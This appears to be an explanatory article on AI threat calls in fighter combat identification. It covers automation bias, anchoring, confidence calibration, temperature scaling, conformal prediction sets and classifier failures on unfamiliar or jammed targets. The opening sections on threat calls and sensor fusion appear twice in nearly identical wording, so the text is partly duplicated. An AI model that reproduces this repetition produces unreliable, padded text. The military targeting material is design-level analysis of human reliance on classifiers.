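# Displaying Classifier Confidence and Alternative Hypotheses to Counter Anchoring on AI Threat Calls

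## Machine threat calls and how a pilot becomes anchored on them

Combat identification means establishing what a detected aircraft, ship or vehicle is, and above all whose side it is on, before anyone fires at it. In a modern fighter, software does much of this work. A program called a classifier labels each contact (any object the sensors have picked up) on the pilot's display as friendly, hostile, unknown or a particular type of aircraft. This label, known as a threat call, saves time that the pilot may not have, but it is sometimes wrong. A pilot who has read "hostile" may weigh the remaining evidence differently from one who has seen no label. Designers have four main remedies: alerts graded by likelihood, displays of the system's uncertainty, lists of competing identifications, and steps that make the pilot judge before accepting the machine's answer.

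Mistakes in both directions kill people. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress, attributes 24 percent of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War to friendly fire. Misidentification was only part of the cause, and bad navigation and poor communication contribute at least as often. It also warns that overly strict precautions against friendly fire can lead to more losses to the enemy than they prevent.

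### From sensor readings to a label

In the oldest electronic method of identification, an interrogator sends coded radio pulses and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies with its own code. The Mark XII system that the Office of Technology Assessment describes sends queries at 1.03 gigahertz and replies at 1.09, and has an encrypted mode in which the transponder ignores invalid queries. A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is poor evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken, jammed or switched off. Several pilots said that over Vietnam they turned theirs off when they entered enemy airspace, for fear that a reply would give them away.

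To find enemies among the silent contacts, a fighter needs methods that work without the target's help. Radar can detect how the spinning blades of a jet engine shift the frequency of the echo in a pattern peculiar to that engine, but this identifies the engine, not the aircraft, and works only from suitable angles. High-resolution radar uses pulses a few billionths of a second long, short enough to separate the reflecting surfaces of an airframe. Software then compares the result with a catalogue, which must hold every relevant aircraft from every angle. Receivers can also pick up the contact's own radio and radar transmissions, whose frequencies and pulse shapes are characteristic of the equipment. An infrared camera adds an image, and a data link brings in what other aircraft and ground stations have observed. Flight behaviour is also evidence. Few would dispute that an aircraft seen taking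 off from an enemy airfield is an enemy, but the inference no longer holds if the radar loses the aircraft behind a mountain and then finds something on the other side. None of these methods is conclusive alone, and even identifying the type correctly may not show which side an aircraft is on, since both sides in the Gulf War flew some of the same equipment.

*F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* (Lemons, Carrington et al., 2018) describes how the fighter's fusion software combines sensor readings. When a measurement arrives, the software determines whether it belongs to a contact it is already tracking or to a new one. It then updates the contact's position, velocity and estimated identity (affiliation, class and type), with a confidence attached to the identity. About once a second, it also checks each track for gaps and directs the sensors to fill them. A rule that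 the pilot can program sets how much evidence and confidence are needed to declare an identity. Because the rule reduces a graded confidence to a yes or no, a contact that barely passed the threshold looks the same as one that passed it easily, unless the display shows the confidence along with the label.

Fusion can also introduce errors that the label doesn't show. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, notes that good evidence is often sparse or late, and that when two tracks cross, evidence about an enemy may be assigned to an airliner. The calculation itself can also mislead. Suppose one doctor puts a headache at 99 percent migraine and 1 percent stroke, and another at 99 percent allergy and 1 percent stroke. Standard methods multiply the opinions, discard contradictory combinations and rescale the rest to add up to 1. Stroke is the only diagnosis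 the doctors share, so its product, 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, is rescaled to 1. Farrell's preferred method omits the rescaling and leaves 99.99 percent of the belief on "something neither doctor considered". With sensors instead of doctors, the standard methods can give a contact a fully confident label that both sensors rated very unlikely.

Learned classifiers are now entering this chain. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in February that a machine-learning model had put its own combat identification on an F-35 pilot's display during a test flight in Nevada, the first time a tactical AI model had done so in the air. Engineers could retrain the model on a new emitter within minutes and reload it for the next flight. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that the company gave few details about how the model works, and that "emitters" usually means radios and radars. The company lists faster pilot decisions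 among the benefits but gives no error rate, and faster decisions help only if the pilot still catches the wrong calls.

### Anchoring and automation bias

Suppose a contact is 40 miles ahead and closing. It has not answered the transponder query. Its engine pattern fits a fighter that both sides fly, and the receiver has picked up one short burst resembling an enemy radar signal. The classifier puts the probability that the contact is hostile at 70 percent, and the display reads "hostile". In fact, the aircraft is friendly and its transponder has failed.

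Two different biases can distort a pilot's judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking the available evidence. A pilot with this bias reads "hostile" and never asks the controller whether a friendly aircraft is overdue. The same bias causes errors of omission, when the system raises no alarm and the pilot therefore doesn't look for a threat. Anchoring is the tendency for judgment to stay close to the first value or verdict, whether or not it came from a machine. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number draws later estimates towards it. An anchored pilot may call the controller and study the radar return, yet read each ambiguous item as support for "hostile" and stop adjusting too soon.

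Anchoring on machine advice overlaps with automation bias, and some researchers treat it as a form of that bias. I think the distinction still matters for design.

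## Machine threat calls and how a pilot becomes anchored on them

Combat identification means establishing what a detected aircraft, ship or vehicle is, and above all whose side it is on, before anyone fires at it. In a modern fighter, software does much of this work. A program called a classifier sorts each contact (any object the sensors have picked up) into one of several classes, such as friendly, hostile, unknown, or a particular type of aircraft. The resulting label on the pilot's display is a threat call. It saves time when the pilot may have little, but it is sometimes wrong. A pilot who has already read "hostile" may weigh the remaining evidence differently from one who has seen no label. Designers have four main remedies: alerts graded by likelihood, displays of the system's uncertainty, lists of competing identifications, and steps that make the pilot judge before accepting the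 machine's answer.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress, attributes 24 percent of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War to friendly fire. Bad navigation, poor communication and other failures cause such incidents at least as often as misidentification does. The study also warns that overly strict precautions against friendly fire can lead to more deaths from enemy fire than they prevent from friendly fire.

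### From sensor readings to a label

In the oldest electronic method of telling friend from enemy, an interrogator sends coded radio pulses and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies with its own code. The Mark XII system, as the Office of Technology Assessment describes it, sends queries at 1.03 gigahertz and replies at 1.09, and has an encrypted mode in which the transponder ignores invalid queries. A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is poor evidence that it is an enemy, because the transponder may be broken, jammed or switched off. Several pilots said that in the Vietnam War they turned theirs off when they entered enemy airspace, for fear that a reply would give them away.

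A fighter needs ways to find enemies among the silent contacts without the target's help, and radar provides two. The first uses the spinning blades of a jet engine, which shift the frequency of the radar echo in a pattern specific to that engine. This method identifies the engine rather than the aircraft, and it works only from suitable angles. The second uses high-resolution radar, whose pulses last a few billionths of a second, short enough to separate the reflecting surfaces of an airframe. Software compares the result with a catalogue, which must include every potentially hostile aircraft from every angle.

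Receivers can also pick up the contact's own radio and radar transmissions, whose frequencies and pulse shapes are characteristic of the equipment. An infrared camera can add an image, and a data link provides observations from other aircraft and ground stations. Flight behaviour also helps. An aircraft seen taking off from an enemy airfield can reasonably be assumed to be an enemy, but if the radar loses it behind a mountain and then detects something on the other side, that may be a different aircraft. No single method is conclusive. Even identifying the aircraft type correctly may not show which side it is on, since both sides in the Gulf War used some of the same equipment.

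*F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* (Lemons, Carrington and colleagues, 2018) describes how fusion software combines sensor readings in the F-35 fighter. When a measurement arrives, the software decides whether it belongs to a contact it is already tracking or to a new one. It then updates the contact's position, velocity and estimated identity (affiliation, class and type), with a confidence attached. About once a second, it also checks each track for gaps and tasks the sensors to fill them. A rule that the pilot can program determines when the evidence and confidence are sufficient to declare an identity. This rule turns a graded quantity into a yes or a no. Unless the display shows the confidence along with the label, a contact that barely passed the threshold looks the same as one that passed it easily.

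Fusion can also produce errors that the label doesn't show. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, points out that good evidence is often sparse or late, and that when an enemy's track merges with a civilian's, nobody can be sure afterwards which of the two the earlier evidence describes. Standard methods of combining evidence can produce unwarranted certainty. Suppose one doctor puts a headache at 99 percent migraine and 1 percent stroke, and another at 99 percent allergy and 1 percent stroke. The standard methods multiply the opinions, discard contradictory combinations and rescale the rest to add up to 1. Only stroke remains, at 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and rescaling turns that into certainty. Farrell's preferred method omits the rescaling and leaves 99.99 percent of the belief on something that neither doctor considered. In the same way, the standard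 methods can give a contact a fully confident label that two sensors had both almost ruled out.

Learned classifiers are now entering this chain. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in February that a machine-learning model had put a combat identification on an F-35 pilot's display during a test flight in Nevada, the first time a tactical AI model had done so in the air. Engineers then retrained the model on a new class of emitter within minutes and reloaded it for the next flight. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that the company gave few details of how the model works, and that "emitters" usually means radios and radars. The company lists faster pilot decisions among the benefits, but speed helps only if the pilot still catches the wrong calls, and the announcement gives no error rate.

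### Anchoring and automation bias

A pilot might face a contact that is 40 miles ahead and closing. It has not answered the transponder query. Its engine pattern fits a fighter that both sides fly, and the receiver has picked up one short burst resembling an enemy radar signal. The classifier assigns a 70 percent probability that the contact is hostile, and the display reads "hostile". The aircraft is in fact friendly, and its transponder has failed.

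Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking the available evidence. A pilot with this bias sees the label "hostile" and never asks the controller whether a friendly aircraft is overdue. The bias also causes errors of omission, in which the pilot doesn't look for a threat because the system raised no alarm. Anchoring is the pull of a first value or verdict on later judgment, whether or not a machine supplied it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number draws later estimates towards it. An anchored pilot may well call the controller and study the radar return, but interpret each ambiguous item as support for "hostile" and stop adjusting too soon.

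Anchoring on machine advice overlaps with automation bias, and some researchers treat it as one facet of that bias. The distinction still matters for design, because making the evidence easy to check may help a pilot who would otherwise not look at it, but does little for one who looks with the answer already in mind.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts for automation bias and anchoring. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after at least two weeks, with an AI's estimate in view. The advice improved their performance overall, but it also overturned correct judgments when it was wrong, which the study counted as automation bias and found at a rate of about 7 percent. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate. These results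 suggest that training does not make people immune to either effect, although assessing a still image of tissue is very different from assessing a closing aircraft.

### Measuring the pull

The usual measure of anchoring on advice comes from experiments in which a person gives an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then answers again:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

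Suppose the pilot first puts the chance that the contact is hostile at 30 percent, sees the classifier's 70 percent and settles on 60. The weight is (60 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means that the pilot ignored the advice, and 1 means that the pilot adopted it fully. The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. It gives a negative number when someone moves away from the advice. Researchers often clip such values, but Rosbach and colleagues note that this can mask the true size of the effect.

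A high weight can be reasonable. Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually improves on either, so a weight of about 0.5 is often sensible, though people typically give outside advice only about 0.3. If the classifier is much better than the pilot, 0.75 may be too low. The weight indicates a harmful anchor only when it stays high on wrong advice or exceeds what the adviser's record justifies. The measure is also hard to apply in a cockpit because it requires a first estimate made without the machine, and a pilot may see the contact and its label at the same moment. A pilot who does so has no earlier estimate to serve as an anchor against the machine's.

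Many decisions in the air are also yes-or-no, with no percentage to adjust, so researchers count how often people switch to the machine's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on human reliance on AI and finds that this switch fraction is commonly used, as is the agreement fraction, the share of decisions in which the person agrees with the machine. Neither measure separates good switches from bad ones. For example, a pilot who disagrees with the classifier on 20 contacts and switches on 16 of them has a switch fraction of 80 percent. If the classifier was right on 15 of the 20, and the pilot switched on 12 of those and on 4 of the other 5, the pilot switched 80 percent of the time whether the advice was right or wrong, and has shown no ability to tell good advice from bad. Newer experiments therefore report separate switch rates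 for correct and incorrect advice.

### Four ways to loosen the anchor

A likelihood-graded alert replaces the single alarm with several levels. The 70 percent contact would appear as "possible hostile", perhaps in amber, while a red "probable hostile" would require stronger evidence. The level influences the pilot's first reaction, including whether to drop other tasks and whether to respond at once or look further. The pilot has nothing to read beyond the alert itself, but gets only a coarse idea of the odds.

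An uncertainty display shows the classifier's confidence beside the threat label, as a number ("hostile, 70 percent"), a word, a bar, or an icon that blurs as confidence falls. It is meant to help the pilot decide how much weight to give the label. A pilot who sees 70 percent on one contact and 98 percent on another has reason to rely more on the second call, provided that the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its confidence figures match its actual success rate.

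A competing-hypotheses display would show the same contact as an enemy fighter, a friendly fighter of the same type with a dead transponder, or something else, possibly with the evidence for and against each. It affects which explanations the pilot considers. The missing reply fits the first two entries, which is easy to overlook when the screen shows only one. Farrell's two doctors illustrate the risk that a list without the true answer can mislead as badly as a single label. An entry for "none of these" guards against that but gives the pilot one more thing to read.

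Cognitive forcing makes the pilot assess a contact before accepting the classifier's call. The display might withhold the call until the pilot has entered one, or block confirmation until the pilot has checked a second source. In the example, the pilot would look at the silent transponder and the shared engine type before "hostile" appeared, and so would form a judgment before there was a machine verdict to anchor on. The technique also adds time to every contact, including those the classifier identifies correctly.

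### Two ways to fail, and how to count them

Over-reliance is accepting wrong machine advice. In air combat it can mean firing on a friendly aircraft, or ignoring an enemy that the software has labelled friendly. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, which can mean holding fire while a real enemy shoots.

A display that leads a pilot to accept fewer wrong calls can also lead the pilot to reject more right ones, because it may lower trust in every call without helping the pilot pick out the bad ones. Suppose the AI makes 100 calls, 90 right and 10 wrong. A pilot who accepts them all makes 10 errors. If a prominent uncertainty warning leads the pilot to reject one in five of both the right and the wrong calls, the pilot accepts only 8 wrong calls but rejects 18 right ones. On a yes-or-no question, where rejecting a right call means giving a wrong answer, the total rises to 26 errors.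 An experiment that reported only the drop from 10 to 8 would make this display look successful. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the measures that improved appropriate reliance, and showing the AI's uncertainty among those with no effect. However, each of those entries cites a single experiment, and 20 of the 22 studies in their review tested novices.

Signal detection theory separates real improvement from mere caution. Sensitivity is how well a person tells hostile from friendly contacts, and response bias is how readily the person says "hostile". Both are calculated from the hit rate H, the share of hostile contacts that the person calls hostile, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of friendly contacts that the person calls hostile. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and bias is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. A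 negative c means the person leans towards "hostile".

A pilot with 90 percent hits and 20 percent false alarms has a d′ of about 2.1 and a c of −0.22. If a new alert raises hits to 96 percent and false alarms to 36 percent, d′ is still about 2.1, but c falls to −0.70. The pilot has become more willing to call a contact hostile but no better at telling which contacts are hostile. Whether the extra hits justify the extra false alarms depends on how many of the contacts are hostile and how serious each kind of error is.

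The remaining measure is decision time, from when the contact or its label appears to when the pilot commits. Two fighters flying head-on, each at 300 metres a second, get three kilometres closer in five seconds, so a technique that improves d′ but adds five seconds to the decision may be worthwhile at long range and not at short range.

### When the confidence figure is itself an anchor

A confidence score meant to reduce anchoring on a label can strengthen it when the score is high. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports an experiment on breast cancer diagnosis in which low confidence scores reduced trust in the system and agreement with it, and made diagnosis take longer. High scores raised trust slightly, which is the intended effect when the scores are warranted but leads to over-reliance when they are not.

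Seeing the classifier's confidence may also change how confident people are in their own judgement. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict other people's incomes in three sets of 40, first alone, then with an AI that stated its confidence, then alone again. Their confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's and stayed there after the AI was removed. Immediate feedback on whether each answer was right weakened the effect, but a pilot seldom learns so quickly what a distant contact was. Predicting incomes involves none of the danger of combat, so the size of the effect may differ in a cockpit, but the mechanism is plausible there, and sensor fusion adds to it. The classifier's 95 percent already takes the radar return into account, so a pilot who reads the figure, looks at the same return and becomes more confident has counted the same evidence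 twice.

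## What a confidence figure means: probability, calibration and prediction sets

A pilot who sees "hostile, 95 percent" will naturally assume that about 95 of every 100 such contacts are hostile. That assumption is justified only if someone has checked the classifier's figures against its actual results, and only for contacts like those checked.

### From scores to percentages

The last layer of a neural-network classifier produces one raw score for each class. These scores can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

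p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the score for class k, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a contact scores 2.0 for hostile, 0.5 for friendly and 0 for neutral. The exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1.00, which add up to 10.04, so the softmax values are 74, 16 and 10 percent. The display shows the largest value as "hostile, 74 percent".

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that nothing in this arithmetic makes the confidence figure agree with the hit rate. Any agreement has to come from training, which can also undermine it. A network usually learns by reducing a penalty of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the correct class. Raising p from 90 to 99 percent on an example it already classifies correctly cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010. A large network that gets nearly every training example right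 can therefore keep lowering its penalty by becoming more confident, without a matching rise in its accuracy on new examples.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives this explanation for overconfidence in the image classifiers of the time. On a benchmark with 100 classes, a 110-layer network was more accurate than an old five-layer one, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy.

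### Calibration error and temperature scaling

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, at every confidence level p, the share of correct calls is p. No finite test can check every value of p, so researchers sort the calls into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of calls in bin m, n is the total, and the other two terms are the bin's share of correct calls and its average confidence. Suppose a classifier makes 100 calls, which fall into two bins. One bin has 60 calls with an average confidence of 95 percent, of which 48 (80 percent) are correct. The other has 40 calls with an average confidence of 65 percent, of which 26 (65 percent) are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. This average does not show that all of the error lies in the high-confidence calls, which a pilot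 is most likely to act on at once.

The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by one number, T, before the softmax. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest penalty on examples outside the training set. A T above 1 makes the classifier less confident, and a T below 1 makes it more confident. With T = 2, the contact above becomes 54 percent hostile, 26 percent friendly and 20 percent neutral. The order of the classes never changes, so the label and the accuracy stay the same. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 percent.

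Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that recent image classifiers were instead underconfident on familiar kinds of images. Temperature scaling again helped, reducing the ECE of one of them, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. But on images at the highest of five corruption levels, it raised the ECE of a network called EVA by 0.034. A correction fitted to clean sensor data may therefore make confidence figures less reliable when the data are poor.

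A useless display can also have a low ECE. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes, a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy gives an ECE of zero. A classifier that is right 85 percent of the time could show "85 percent" beside every call, and the pilot would not know which calls to doubt. This failure shows up in a separate measure, the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct call has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A confidence figure needs to do well on both measures to reduce anchoring on the contacts where the pilot should doubt the call.

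### The same 90 percent in a different sky

Even a well-calibrated figure holds only for a particular mix of contacts. Suppose that engineers trained and tested a classifier on equal numbers of hostile and friendly contacts, and that it gives a new contact a 90 percent probability of being hostile. The effect of the mix is easiest to see in odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability of its opposite. Bayes' rule then becomes a multiplication:

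odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a hostile contact is to produce this sensor reading than a friendly one. In the training data, the prior odds (the odds before any evidence) were 1 to 1, and 90 percent is odds of 9 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 9. If one contact in ten is hostile where the pilot is flying, the prior odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 9 gives odds of 1 to 1, a 50 percent probability that the contact is hostile.

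Counting contacts gives the same answer. Among 1,000 contacts, 100 are hostile and 900 are friendly. If the classifier labels 45 percent of the hostile contacts and 5 percent of the friendly ones "hostile, 90 percent", then 45 of each kind carry that label.

Temperature scaling on the balanced data cannot reveal this problem, because the figure is correct on those data. Software could adjust the odds for the local base rate, but that rate varies by place and hour, and nobody knows it exactly. The pilot would also need to know whether the software had made the adjustment, because discounting an already adjusted figure would count the base rate twice.

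### What the pilot's own judgment adds

Suppose the pilot also judges the contact to be hostile, a judgment the pilot makes four times as often for hostile contacts as for friendly ones. If that judgment rests on independent evidence, such as a controller's report that no friendly flight is due in the area, the odds that the contact is hostile rise from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. Evidence is independent if, among contacts of the same true identity, an error in one source does not make an error in the other more likely.

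If the pilot has looked only at the same radar return as the classifier, and the classifier has already extracted all the information in it, the pilot's judgment adds nothing and the probability is still 50 percent. But a pilot who counts the return twice will put the probability at 80 percent.

| Share of contacts that are hostile | True probability after the classifier's "90 percent" | After an independent judgment with a likelihood ratio of 4 as well |
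|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 97% |
| 25% | 75% | 92% |
| 10% | 50% | 80% |
| 2% | 16% | 42% |

Real cases often lie between these extremes, because a pilot may notice something in the return that the classifier handles badly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat an AI's advice as independent of what they already know, when in fact the two overlap to varying degrees. In this model, the benefit of the advice is the information it adds minus the loss from combining it badly. With little overlap, people gain from the advice despite their mistake. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a stronger one helps. With high overlap, the best arrangement is always for the person to decide alone if the AI is weak, or for the AI to decide alone if it is strong.

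The model is theoretical, and nobody has measured the overlap for a fighter pilot. It suggests that fusion has a drawback, because once engineers feed a source into the classifier, the pilot can no longer use it as an independent check. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines a measure of how much a signal could improve decisions someone has already made. With records from exercises, designers could use this measure to estimate which sources could still improve on the classifier's calls.

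The opposite mistake is also possible. A calibrated probability reflects only the information the model had, as Hullman and colleagues note, so a pilot with strong evidence the model lacked can make a worse decision by following the figure.

Even when cognitive forcing makes the pilot answer first, the pilot's agreement with the classifier is weak confirmation if both answers come from the same radar return, because the two judgments are not independent.

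### Building a prediction set

Split conformal prediction is a method for building a prediction set, a list of possible identities that contains the true one with a chosen frequency. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure:

1. Set aside n examples of known identity that the classifier did not see in training.
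2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to its true class. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the acceptable miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new contact, list every class for which 1 minus the classifier's probability is no greater than the threshold.

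With n = 99 and α = 0.05, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, any class with a probability of at least 15 percent goes on the list. A contact at 70 percent enemy fighter, 22 percent friendly fighter and 8 percent airliner gets a list of two classes, enemy fighter and friendly fighter. A contact at 97, 2 and 1 percent gets only enemy fighter.

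The method works because, if the new contact comes from the same population as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among theirs. In 95 of those positions, it is no greater than the 95th smallest calibration score, so the true class is on the list. If no two scores are equal, the probability of this is exactly 95 percent, however bad the classifier is. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) applies the same rank rule to warnings in flight tests, so that the system misses no more than a chosen share of dangerous cases.

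A bad classifier has to produce long lists to meet this guarantee. A list of every possible class always includes the correct one, but it doesn't help a pilot.

### Limits of the guarantee

The 95 percent is an average over many contacts and over many possible sets of calibration examples. With only 99 examples, the true coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so an unlucky set could leave it near 91 percent. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 examples for most purposes.

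The guarantee also does not apply to any one contact. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90 percent of people belong to one group and 10 percent to another. Prediction sets that always contain the truth for the large group and never for the small one still achieve 90 percent coverage. Similarly, a system with 95 percent coverage could include the correct type for every common aircraft but never for a rare enemy fighter that makes up 5 percent of the traffic.

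Engineers can reduce this risk by calculating a separate threshold for each class. The guarantee then also holds when the base rate changes, because the threshold for enemy fighters depends only on examples of enemy fighters. With a single threshold calculated from equal numbers of hostile and friendly contacts, the guarantee no longer holds where one contact in ten is hostile. But at α = 0.05, separate thresholds require at least 19 examples of each class, and there may well be fewer recordings than that of a new enemy aircraft. With only 18, the threshold would be the 19th smallest score, which does not exist, so the class has to go on every list.

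If the classifier has no class for an aircraft, an ordinary list cannot contain the right answer. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) adds a "joker" entry, which stands for any class not yet seen. The joker stays on the list unless the evidence against a new class is strong enough. This is a principled form of the "none of these" entry, but its guarantee requires that new cases arise in the same way as the calibration cases. An enemy who hides a new aircraft until the war starts, jams the radar or imitates a friendly signal deliberately breaks that condition. Some conformal methods adjust their threshold after each miss, but they need the true identities soon afterwards, which may never become known in combat.

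### Choosing from a prediction set

A pilot with no other information can decide directly from a calibrated probability. If firing on a friend is nine times as bad as letting an enemy go, the pilot should fire only when the probability that the contact is hostile exceeds 90 percent. A prediction set contains no such probability, and Hullman and colleagues argue that its best use is therefore underdefined. They list several strategies that a person might reasonably follow.

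These strategies can lead to very different beliefs. Suppose the contact's list contains an enemy fighter and a friendly fighter, and local traffic is 10 percent enemy fighters, 30 percent friendly fighters and 60 percent airliners. A pilot who divides the probability equally between the two entries puts the chance of an enemy at 50 percent. A pilot who assumes a 95 percent chance that the list contains the true identity, and divides that according to the base rates, gets 0.95 × 0.10 / 0.40, or 24 percent. This second calculation wrongly applies the average coverage to this particular list. A very cautious pilot assigns no probabilities and picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad, which here probably means holding fire. The ideal user would know how often each identity turns out to be true when exactly this list appears, but few pilots could know that.

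People may also use a prediction set at different points in a decision. In an image-labelling study that Hullman and colleagues discuss, some participants formed their own answer and then checked whether it was in the set, while others considered only the labels in the set. A pilot who checks the set afterwards forms their own judgment first, much as with cognitive forcing, whereas a pilot who chooses from the set is anchored on several answers instead of one. Human trials are needed to test whether people decide better with such sets.

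### Unfamiliar, jammed and deceptive targets

Confidence is most useful when a classifier is shown something it was not trained on, but recent tests on radar images show that it can work poorly then. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on two of three ship types (cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels) and tested whether low confidence would reveal the third. They repeated this for each type in two image collections, using six pretrained models. In three of the six combinations of ship type and collection, even the best model's softmax confidence had an AUROC of only 0.42 to 0.46. Chance is 0.5, so confidence in those cases tended to be higher on the unknown ships than on the familiar ones.

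Measuring how far an image lies from the average of each known class worked better in some cases. The best AUROC for unknown tankers was 0.88 in one collection but 0.48 in the other. The distance measure was also often close to guessing at spotting ordinary mistakes among the known types. A single confidence figure is therefore a poor way to convey both which known type a contact most resembles and whether it is a known type at all.

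These warnings can also depend on chance differences between training runs. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), four trained instances of a radar-image classifier flagged from about 45 to 93 percent of the same 1,345 images as outliers.

Missing reference data can lead a system to give a specific wrong answer when it should show "unknown". Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. The training images showed all 40 types from a shallow downward angle of 15 degrees, but only 30 of them from 60 degrees as well. When tested on the other 10 types at 60 degrees, the network identified 9 percent correctly and labeled 89.5 percent as one of the 30. Accuracy was higher, at 22 percent, when none of the 40 types had training images at 60 degrees. The network had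 apparently learned to associate the steep angle with the vehicles it had seen from there. Shaya describes these errors as confident misidentifications, though the experiment measured labels, not confidence scores.

The networks also relied on the ground around the vehicles. On MSTAR, a standard collection of radar images of military vehicles, a network still identified the vehicle correctly 73 percent of the time after Shaya blanked it out. On the newer civilian images, accuracy fell from 97 percent in familiar scenes to 23 percent in new ones. These results qualify the earlier assumption that a classifier extracts everything in the data. If it has learned to recognize the background instead of the vehicle, a person looking at the same image may add information.

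An airborne target has less clutter around it, but the viewing angle still matters. Long-range radars often reduce an echo to a high-resolution range profile, a one-dimensional trace of its strength along the line of sight. *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* (2026) found that classifiers did better when they were also given the angle between the radar and the target. Since a fighter often has an estimate of that angle, software could warn the pilot when the reference library has no examples from a similar one. Shaya proposes a similar rule for passing images to a human analyst, which does not depend on the network's confidence.

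Jamming adds false components to the same trace. *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* (2025) reports about 97 percent accuracy for a network that uses prior information about the jamming, when the jamming resembles the training data. This result does not show that the confidence figure would fall if an enemy used a new kind of jamming. According to *JointHRRP-Net* (2026), most recognition methods still assume little or no interference, and tests of whether they can reject unknown targets tend to use fairly clean signals.

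There is even less public evidence on combat aircraft. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) notes that no common public dataset exists for recognising the intentions of military targets, and evaluates its method on one-to-one engagements from a custom dataset. The results on ships and ground vehicles therefore show what kinds of failure to expect in a fighter, but not how often to expect them.

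### Asking a vision-language model how sure it is

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, are beginning to appear in target recognition. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes one whose best version reached 98 percent accuracy on MSTAR, the collection on which Shaya's network did well without seeing the vehicles. Such a model can include a confidence figure in its answer, or software can read the probabilities that the model assigned to the words it produced.

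The wording of the request can change the confidence figure. Srivastava, Diller and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial-Semantic Uncertainty in VLM-Based Target Search*, tried six ways of getting confidence from GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, on 500 artificial targets such as a red striped triangle. Accuracy ranged from 89 to 93 percent, but the quality of the confidence figures varied much more. Asking for a score for each possible answer, which software then converted into probabilities, gave the lowest rate of false confidence, 2.1 percent. Asking for probabilities directly gave the lowest ECE, 0.047. For threat calls, a low rate of false confidence seems more important than a low ECE.

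A model's stated confidence may also contain less information than its internal probabilities. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two small models on 100 food photographs, both clean and degraded in various ways. One model, Qwen2-VL-2B, had an average stated confidence of 87 to 90 percent in every condition. Under strong glare, where it made 13 mistakes, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.91 for its internal probability. It made only one mistake in the clean condition, so the comparison there means little.

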